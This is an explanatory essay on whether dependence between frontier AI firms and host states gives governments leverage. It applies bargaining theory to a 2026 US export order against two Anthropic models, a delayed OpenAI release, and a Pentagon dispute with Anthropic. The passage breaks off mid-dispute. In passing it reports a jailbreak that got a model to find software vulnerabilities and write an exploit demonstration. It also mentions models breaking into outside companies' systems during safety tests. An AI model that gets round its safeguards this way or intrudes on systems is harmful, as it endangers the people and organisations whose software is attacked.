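# Mutual dependence between AI firms and states, and whether it gives governments leverage

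## The claim that AI firms need states, and how need becomes leverage

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments of the countries where they work depend on each other. Governments use AI systems in administration, intelligence and defence, and they look to the companies for investment, growth and an advantage over rival countries. The companies need electricity, land, buyers and legal protection, and public authorities control or influence the supply of each. Only a few firms build frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time. They train and run these models on compute, meaning chips and data centres. Most of these firms have their headquarters, data centres and key staff in a small number of host states, above all the United States and China.

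This mutual dependence has raised the worry that governments may not enforce their rules on AI firms. A government that relies on two or three firms for intelligence analysis, cyber defence and a good part of its economic growth may be unable to punish them without harming itself. Shutting down a firm's model would also take it away from the ministries that use it. If officials are unwilling to do that, the firm can treat the rules as optional. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, observes that the leading companies have already made large parts of the economy dependent on their success. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, cite Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7% of GDP in 2024. They argue that firms in such a position could deter strict oversight just by threatening to relocate.

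AI firms clearly depend on states, but whether this gives governments leverage is harder to determine. Dependence is how much one side would lose if the other withdrew what it supplies, after finding the best substitute. Leverage is the ability to change what another party does because it depends on you. The common reply conflates the two by arguing that because firms need the state just as much as it needs them, a determined enough government can always make them comply.

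### What the firms get from the state

People who make the reply usually name some or all of six inputs.

| Input | Who controls it | What a firm could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Utilities and grid operators, under public regulators | On-site power (electricity generated at the data centre itself), or a site on another grid |
| Permits | Mostly local and regional authorities, for land, air and water | A site in another county or country |
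| Export licences (permission to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals) | National governments | Customers at home, or products that fall outside the controls |
| Property rights | Legislatures, which write them, and courts, which apply them | Secrecy, contracts and technical locks |
| Courts | Judges, who do not take orders from regulators | Private arbitration, though collecting on an award may still take a court |
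| Security | Police, intelligence services and armed forces | Private guards and in-house cyber defence, with no real substitute against a hostile state |

Officials decide on permits, export licences and often large power connections case by case, so they can refuse one firm without affecting the others. Firms probably need property rights, courts and protection from attack most of all, but these are also the inputs a regulator could least plausibly withhold, because under the rule of law a government supplies them to everyone. To deny them to one AI company, it would have to break its own law, and it would frighten other investors.

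No single official holds all six either. An agency that enforces an AI safety rule does not run the grid, issue zoning permits or decide court cases. To use the firm's need for electricity as leverage, it would have to persuade a utility, a utility regulator and perhaps a governor to act on its behalf, and each has its own reasons to want the data centre.

### The dispute over technology firms and states

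The exchange about AI firms continues a wider argument over whether large technology companies have become rivals to states. Ian Bremmer, who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, set out one side in his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Technopolar Moment". In a technopolar world, a handful of technology companies compete with states for influence over economies, societies and geopolitics. Bremmer pointed to the days after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when the big platforms responded without any request from the government or the police. He proposed thinking of the biggest technology companies as similar to states.

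Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, took the other side in *Foreign Policy* that November, in an essay excerpted in the Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). Walt noted that people in an emergency turn to the government, not to the head of Apple. Companies have limited liability and legal personhood because governments granted them. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government blocked the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson has since applied this point to AI firms.

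A year after Walt, the political scientist Drezner gave more examples of governments asserting power over technology firms in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. The Chinese government had asserted control over the video app TikTok to prevent its sale to an American firm, and a company insider told the *Washington Post* that Beijing "would rather have the company die than have it sold". Washington had restricted semiconductor exports to China even though the order hurt Apple and Intel. When Elon Musk bought Twitter, the European commissioner Thierry Breton publicly reminded him that the platform would have to follow European rules, and Musk did not answer back. Drezner thinks capital often depends on the state, the reverse of the structural dependence Marxists describe.

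These cases show that governments can hurt technology firms and sometimes will, but they are weaker evidence that governments can make firms obey. The United States restricted chip exports to slow China and accepted the harm to Apple and Intel; it was not trying to change how those firms behaved. Beijing's willingness to let TikTok shut down is closer to evidence of control, since it stopped a sale, but the motive was again rivalry with another state. Only the Breton episode concerns a regulator and its rule, and it consists of a public reminder followed by silence.

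Bremmer has since moved some way towards the critics. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, a 2025 summary of a second *Foreign Affairs* essay, he still holds that the companies' power has grown. His chief example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink kept Ukraine online in 2022, but Musk later refused to extend it to Crimea for a Ukrainian naval attack, even when the Pentagon tried to change his mind. Bremmer now adds that states struck back with export bans, blacklists and industrial policy, and that frontier technologies, including AI, cannot scale without state support.

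That last admission is close to the reply about AI firms, but Bremmer draws a different lesson from it. Because technology leaders needed Washington, some set out to capture it. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election and then received wide authority over the federal government. Bremmer fears that state and corporate power will fuse, leaving public institutions to serve a narrow technology elite. This possibility is a reason not to assume that a firm will obey a state it needs, because the firm can also try to gain influence over whoever makes the state's demands.

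### Levers on both sides

Singh and Reuel sort interactions between governments and AI companies into four groups instead of treating them as a single contest. The groups are state action that strengthens firms, state action that weakens them, corporate action that strengthens states, and corporate action that weakens states. Within each group they list political, economic and technical mechanisms. The mechanisms available to states include antitrust suits, fines, export controls, mandatory audits and limits on access to semiconductors, while those available to firms include lobbying, refusing to comply, keeping their models closed to inspection, and relocating.

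In the framework, a state can strengthen AI firms by giving them priority access to the grid or weaken them by blocking that access. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, more than double the present amount. From this they infer that a state could reassert control by cutting AI firms off from state-backed grids, or "simply threatening to".

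None of Singh and Reuel's four case studies tests the idea. They cover election interference on Meta's platforms, the European Union's digital laws, DeepSeek's service to the Chinese state, and the second Trump administration's support for American AI companies. The European case comes closest to testing state power over firms, but it describes the obligations and maximum fines and gives no example of a company changing its conduct under threat. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they don't measure either side's power or consider countermeasures. Leaving out countermeasures matters here because a firm that expects to lose its grid connection can buy generators, and a government that expects an AI firm to leave may drop its demands.

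### From dependence to power

The idea that dependence gives power has an exact source. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to talk of "powerful" people or groups, on the ground that power belongs to a relation between two parties. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can provide, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, counting the cost of doing so. Emerson then equated the two concepts:

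P(A over B) = D(B on A)

In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. He defined this power as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome. It becomes visible only when A demands something that B does not want to do.

Emerson's equation of power with dependence holds in both directions, so two parties can each have power over the other. He insisted that equal amounts do not cancel out, and that each party may still exert a great deal of control. On this account, the worry about AI and the reply to it can both be true. A firm gains power when a government relies on it, even if the firm also relies on the government and gives it power in return.

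Emerson also described how the weaker party in an unequal relation can restore the balance. If an AI firm depends more on the state than the state depends on it, the firm can reduce its need for what the state provides, for instance by building models that use less electricity, or it can find another supplier. It can also make the state more dependent on it, either by taking on defence or administrative work that raises its value to the government or by joining with other firms so that the government has nobody else to turn to. The last two moves leave the firm's own needs unchanged, so an observer who tracked only how much AI firms need from states would miss them.

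Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye brought similar reasoning into international relations in 1977. In *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of the fourth edition of their book, Keohane and Nye (2012) argue that influence comes from unequal dependence. The less dependent party can threaten to change the relationship because it would lose less from the change. They intended the framework to cover relations between multinational companies and governments as well as between states.

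Their most useful distinction is between sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is the harm an outside change does before the affected party has altered its policies, and vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adjusted. If two countries each import 35% of their petroleum, one that can switch to domestic supplies at moderate cost is far less vulnerable to a price rise than one that cannot. The same goes for data centres. Two firms that draw all their power from the public grid may lose the same amount in the first week of a disconnection, but if one can bring in gas turbines within months, it will lose much less over the year. Vulnerability therefore depends on the outside option, the best a party can do if the relationship ends, so the share of power that a firm draws from the grid is a poor measure of its vulnerability.

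Being less dependent gives a party potential power, but Keohane and Nye cautioned that when bargaining turns this into actual influence, "a lot is often lost in the translation". They gave two reasons that also apply to AI. The more dependent party may care more about the issue and be willing to suffer more, as North Vietnam was against the United States. The less dependent party may also be divided. In the grain trade of 1972 to 1975, the United States had better alternatives to selling than the Soviet Union had to buying, since without the grain Moscow would have had to slaughter livestock and cut meat consumption. But Washington could use that advantage only as long as interest groups with a stake in the trade did not control its policy. Investors, chip makers, utilities, and the government departments that use the models have a similar stake in AI.

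They also qualify the appeal to force. They rank military power above economic power, but using it has the greatest downsides, and a threat to use it is often hard to make credible. A company that knows a state could in principle send soldiers into a data centre still knows very little about what will happen if it misses a reporting deadline.

The balance can also shift towards the state over time. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), using a model known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company builds a mine or an oil field, the host government has to attract it, so the first deal favours the company. Afterwards the company has a sunk investment, meaning money spent on something that it cannot move or resell for what it cost. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004)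 that the company's assets then become hostages, so the government can impose more conditions. Eden (2000) finds another asymmetry in Vernon's work, in that the state confers legitimacy on the companies within its borders.

A finished data centre looks like a hostage of this kind, since nobody can move the building or its substation. Still, the pattern has limits even in the industries where Vernon found it. Sauvant and Wells (2021) argue in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* that investment treaties now protect foreign investors from renegotiation, so a government must get the terms right in the original contract. A government that forces worse terms on one investor may also deter the next, which is a serious problem for a country that hopes to attract more data centres.

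### When a threat is worth carrying out

Emerson, Keohane and Nye, and Vernon all explain why a government might be able to harm a firm, but whether the firm gives way depends on what it expects the government to do. The standard source on this is the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) distinguishes two kinds of threat. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked is announcing what they would want to do anyway. Someone who threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour is announcing an act that would hurt both sides and that they would not want to carry out when the time came. The second kind of threat has no effect unless the threatener can arrange their incentives so that carrying it out would be worthwhile, or show that it already would be.

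A threat is credible when the other side expects it to be carried out, because the benefit of doing so would outweigh the harm to whoever made it. The benefit can lie outside the dispute. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more effectively than a private citizen because the company needs a reputation for later accidents. A regulator that oversees many firms is in a similar position. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, adds that a threat harms whoever makes it only if it fails. The government has to disconnect something, and bear the losses, only if the firm refuses, which is also when it has the strongest reason to back down.

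In a simple model of this leverage, a government tells a firm to obey a rule and threatens to withdraw something the firm needs if it refuses. The firm loses c if it obeys, and F if it refuses and the government carries out the threat. Carrying out the threat also means the government loses S, for example local jobs or the use of the firm's models, and gains R, for example an end to a dangerous practice and a reputation for enforcing its rules.

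| What happens | Result for the firm | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|
| The firm obeys | −c | The state gets compliance |
| The firm refuses and the state acts | −F | R − S |
| The firm refuses and the state backs down | 0 | 0 |

The state decides last, and it will act after a refusal only if R > S. The firm cannot observe R and S exactly, so it estimates the probability, q, that the state will act. Its expected loss from refusing is qF, and it obeys only if qF > c.

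Suppose c = 2, F = 10, S = 1 and R = 3. The state would gain 2 by acting, and a firm that understands this puts q near 1. The firm then expects to lose close to 10 by refusing and 2 by obeying, so it obeys. Now suppose the government comes to rely on the firm's models, and S rises to 6. Acting would leave the state 3 worse off. The firm notices and lowers q to 0.1. It now expects to lose only 1 by refusing, so it refuses. The threat no longer works, even though F is still 10 and the firm needs the state as much as before.

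In the failed case the firm would still suffer more than the state, 10 against 6. On Emerson's measure the state has a power advantage of 4, and in Keohane and Nye's terms the asymmetry favours it. The threat still fails because neither side decides by comparing F with S. The state compares S with R, and the firm compares qF with c. A threat can also succeed when the state would lose more than the firm. With c = 2, F = 4, S = 5 and R = 6, the state would still gain on balance by acting, and a firm that put q at 0.9 would face an expected loss of 3.6, more than c, and obey. Schelling made the same point in a footnote, where he wrote that a threat to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the other driver believes it.

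That footnote also applies to the suggestion about the grid. Schelling wrote that a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Disconnecting an AI firm altogether might raise F from 10 to 30, but it would also idle the models that hospitals, banks and ministries use, so S would rise too. If q fell to 0.05 as a result, the firm's expected loss would be 1.5, again below the cost of obeying. A government may do better with a smaller penalty, or with threats made in small steps, than with the most severe one.

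The worry about AI firms is that S, what a government would lose by punishing them, rises as it comes to rely on them. The reply is about F, what the firms would lose. Both can be correct, and either quantity may change as AI becomes more capable. Even a complete list of what AI firms need from states would not by itself show that states have leverage over them, because it would establish only F. Leverage also depends on what the government would lose and gain by acting, and on what the firm believes about both.

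## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required an export licence for two frontier models made by Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Access returned less than three weeks later, after the company added a safeguard and made several promises. The episode is a direct test of whether a host state can stop a leading AI firm, and it allows a rough estimate of what each side loses when that happens.

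### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A clause specified that nothing in that part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* noted that Trump had invoked no statute that could support a compulsory scheme, so the plan depended on the industry's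 cooperation.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to get round its safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

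On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. His main demand was that "until further notice" the company apply for an individual licence before any export of the models, including giving access to a foreign national anywhere in the world (News Times 2026, carrying Bloomberg's account of the letter). Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

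The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. The ban took effect at once and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The company announced that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was removing both models for all users. Its other models stayed online.

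Anthropic complied with the order but objected publicly. It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying that standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Administration officials, however, maintained that Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

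### The settlement

Two weeks of intensive talks followed. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept a low profile to reduce friction, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns.

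On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for some of Mythos 5's intended customers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions were approved, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". Semafor also reported a second American worry, that Mythos had reached a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider.

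Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. In return the government got a technical fix and four commitments. The fix was a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that it stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, at the price of blocking more harmless coding requests. The commitments were:

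- earlier government access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff assigned to help the testers
- prompt warnings to officials about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and advance copies of its threat reports
- teams and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research
- work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard

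All of these commitments were close to what Anthropic already did or wanted. It had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Two of the commitments could also strengthen its position, because officials who test models with Anthropic's engineers on Anthropic's computers come to need the company more. Emerson thought this was one of the ways a weaker party could rebalance an unequal relationship.

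Lutnick described the outcome as a licensing authority would. He wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The legal instrument and the doubts about it

Export controls usually work through published rules that list goods, technologies and destinations. The Commerce Department can also send an is-informed letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to restrict sales to specific parties in China. Broader public controls often follow. Commerce had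 never used the method as widely as it did in the June 2026 order.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations allow Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

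Neither fits easily with the use of a hosted model. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick never identified the other item. It is also unclear whether anyone exports anything when a person abroad types a question into Fable 5. Tech Policy Press points out that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) never leave the United States, and users abroad get only access to the model. The Commerce Department itself concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access, and this suggests that the department does not already have it.

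The government can argue that access may eventually transfer the capability itself, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the replies, a method called distillation. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers this argument but concludes that the existing rules weigh against it. Under those rules, "theoretical or potential access" does not count as a release, and sharing a program's executable code with a foreigner in the United States is not an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers add that the military-intelligence power refers to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered all foreigners, though they accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and judged the legal authority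 plausible but the facts unclear.

Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, also questioned the procedure in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their twelve questions included whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act attaches to controls on emerging technology. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but Commerce can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. S&P Global's (2026) report on the hearing includes no answer from Kessler on the separate process for emerging technologies.

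One of Anthropic's customers, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls while the suit was pending, so Anthropic got its models back before a judge had decided whether using a model can be an export.

The order's doubtful legal basis did little to help Anthropic in June. A firm that believes it would win in court still risks prosecution if it disobeys before a ruling, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the shutdown. A doubtful legal basis hinders the government more the longer it wants an order to last.

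### What the order cost each side

Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales in either of its two statements. Fable 5 was unavailable for about eighteen days, or 5% of a year, so Anthropic would have lost roughly 5% of its annual revenue even if it had made no sales at all in that time. The true loss was probably a small fraction of that, because customers could still use its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which already answered the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Fable 5 had also been on sale for just three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it.

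Lost confidence could have cost Anthropic more. The company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public weeks earlier, when its latest valuation was above $900 billion, and its customers had just learned that a new Claude model could suddenly become unavailable. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted. In late September the company's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A prospectus is written to attract investors, but a company with badly damaged sales would have struggled to make that case.

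The order harmed the government's interests mainly by hurting people it wanted to protect. Mythos 5 was a tool for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers could use them. Wingrove and Metz reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Government agencies were among the users approved on 26 June, so they too had gone two weeks without the new model. Lutnick's order also briefly worked against a policy Trump had set ten days before the shutdown, when he ordered officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for cyber defence, including the most capable models where appropriate.

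Axios reported that losing the models "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, and officials in Europe and elsewhere resented their new dependence on decisions in Washington. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win foreign markets. That forecast concerns repeated restrictions, and a shutdown of less than three weeks was too short to test it. Because the older models stayed available, the immediate loss was small for both the government and Anthropic.

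Lutnick's partial release on 26 June reduced the state's loss (S in the earlier model) but left most of the firm's loss (F) in place. American agencies and infrastructure operators got Mythos 5 back, while Fable 5, which had by far the larger market, stayed offline. Whether or not anyone planned it, the government could then have held out for longer while losing less, although foreign allies were still cut off.

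How much security the government gained is disputed. Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the one exploit demonstration. Many cybersecurity experts agreed that the jailbreak unlocked nothing new, according to an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, though other observers thought Anthropic might have been reckless to release Fable 5 at all. Kessler told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risks. Outsiders cannot easily check that assessment, because officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's model-testing unit, to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the executive order, Gizmodo reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

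The administration also gained a reputation for being willing to restrict models. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That reputation can justify an order with little immediate benefit, as with Schelling's insurance company.

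### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

In late June two White House offices turned next to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time that Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. Reports emerged on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. OpenAI had thus delayed that release by about twelve days in response to a request alone.

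Many observers saw this as licensing. On the day of the preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme had become mandatory approval before release, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every later developer, and that a president with secret and unlimited discretion could favour friends and punish critics. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

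The description is fair for the most advanced American models in June and July, because two leading developers held back products until officials were satisfied. How well it fits later releases is less certain, because the administration has declined to publish the rules. It finished the framework at the end of July and went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models (those whose developers do not release the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and defines neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies conduct a 30-day review, during which the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

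Companies that were not in the discussions could not find out whether the framework applied to them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of these documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

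Meanwhile the administration's public policy moved towards self-regulation. During the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during safety tests. The administration responded on 29 September with a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They promised internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The administration had removed two models over a disputed jailbreak but trusted the firms to supervise themselves after actual break-ins, so having the power to stop a model evidently did not determine when officials would use it.

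As of December 2026, the licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is gone. The review of new models is still formally voluntary, and its details are still secret. Members of Congress have introduced bills to write such powers into statute. Until one passes, the government's strongest means of enforcement is to send another letter like Lutnick's.

### How much power the episode shows

The speed of the shutdown supports the view that the state can stop a leading firm almost at will. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it the same day. Unlike a regulator who threatens a firm's electricity supply, Lutnick needed no other department's approval. The threat was also easy to believe, because prosecuting one company for breaking export law would do the government little harm compared with losing the use of its models. And a hosted model is easy to stop, since its developer can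 switch it off for everyone at once. Lutnick could not have stopped the models this way if Anthropic had published the weights.

Sceptics can point to the firm he chose, since the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, in a quarrel over military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the government was acting on safety concerns or trying to crush a company it disliked. If dislike was part of the motive, a firm on good terms with the White House could reasonably expect gentler treatment and would have less reason to fear the threat. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated GPT-5.6 as the test of whether Anthropic was a special case. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration and was held back anyway, so the government's influence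 extended beyond one unpopular company. But the government asked OpenAI only for a short delay, and nobody knows whether Commerce would have sent OpenAI a letter if it had refused.

The settlement was also easy to accept. Anthropic had to block one jailbreak, tolerate more false alarms and expand work it was already doing with the government. These terms hurt the company far less than keeping its best product off the market would have. Its obedience is therefore little evidence of what it would do if officials demanded something it strongly opposed, such as permanently giving up a profitable model. It would then have reason to fight in court, where the government's legal position is weak.

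The timing also helped the government. It acted when the models were three days old, before ministries, banks and hospitals had built them into their work. A review before release would have the same advantage. Lutnick left Opus 4.8 and the other established Claude models available, and withdrawing those would have been a much harder decision.

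## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When Lutnick restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company obeyed the same day. But in February it had refused a demand from the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and it kept refusing after the department punished it. That dispute is a harder test of state power because officials wanted a concession that Anthropic strongly opposed.

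American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But their terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

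### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

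Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given how serious a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have reassured him.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was less about what the military would do than about who should decide. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) made the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor reserving control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty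 in military operations.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, offered two pieces of evidence for this worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A commander has good reason not to want to consult a supplier during a raid. Still, Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department he did not object to it.

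### Three threats

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

If Anthropic refused, it would lose its work for the Pentagon, including the agreement worth up to $200 million. Hegseth would also designate it a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier from some or all defence work. He said the designation would stop Anthropic from partnering with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the two restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defence orders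 first.

Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of penalties could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone, at least twenty times as much. Most of that revenue was at risk because customers who also worked for the government might have to drop Claude to keep that work.

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei refused. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated its product as essential to it. Lin later cited the same contradiction as a reason to doubt that officials really feared sabotage.

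The Pentagon could consistently describe Claude as both essential and unreliable, since the more an army relies on a product, the more a failure would matter. But the threats to compel Anthropic and to exclude it undermined each other. By raising the Defense Production Act, Hegseth showed that the Pentagon would lose a lot without Claude (a high S, in the earlier model), which gave Anthropic a reason to doubt that he would exclude it. Nobody had established, also, that the act could force a company to sell on terms it had never offered, and compulsion would have left the Pentagon relying on an unwilling supplier for each new model.

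### The designation and the phase-out

Hegseth carried out the threat to exclude Anthropic. At 3:47 pm on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this covered the large cloud companies that supply Anthropic's compute, since they also sell to the military.

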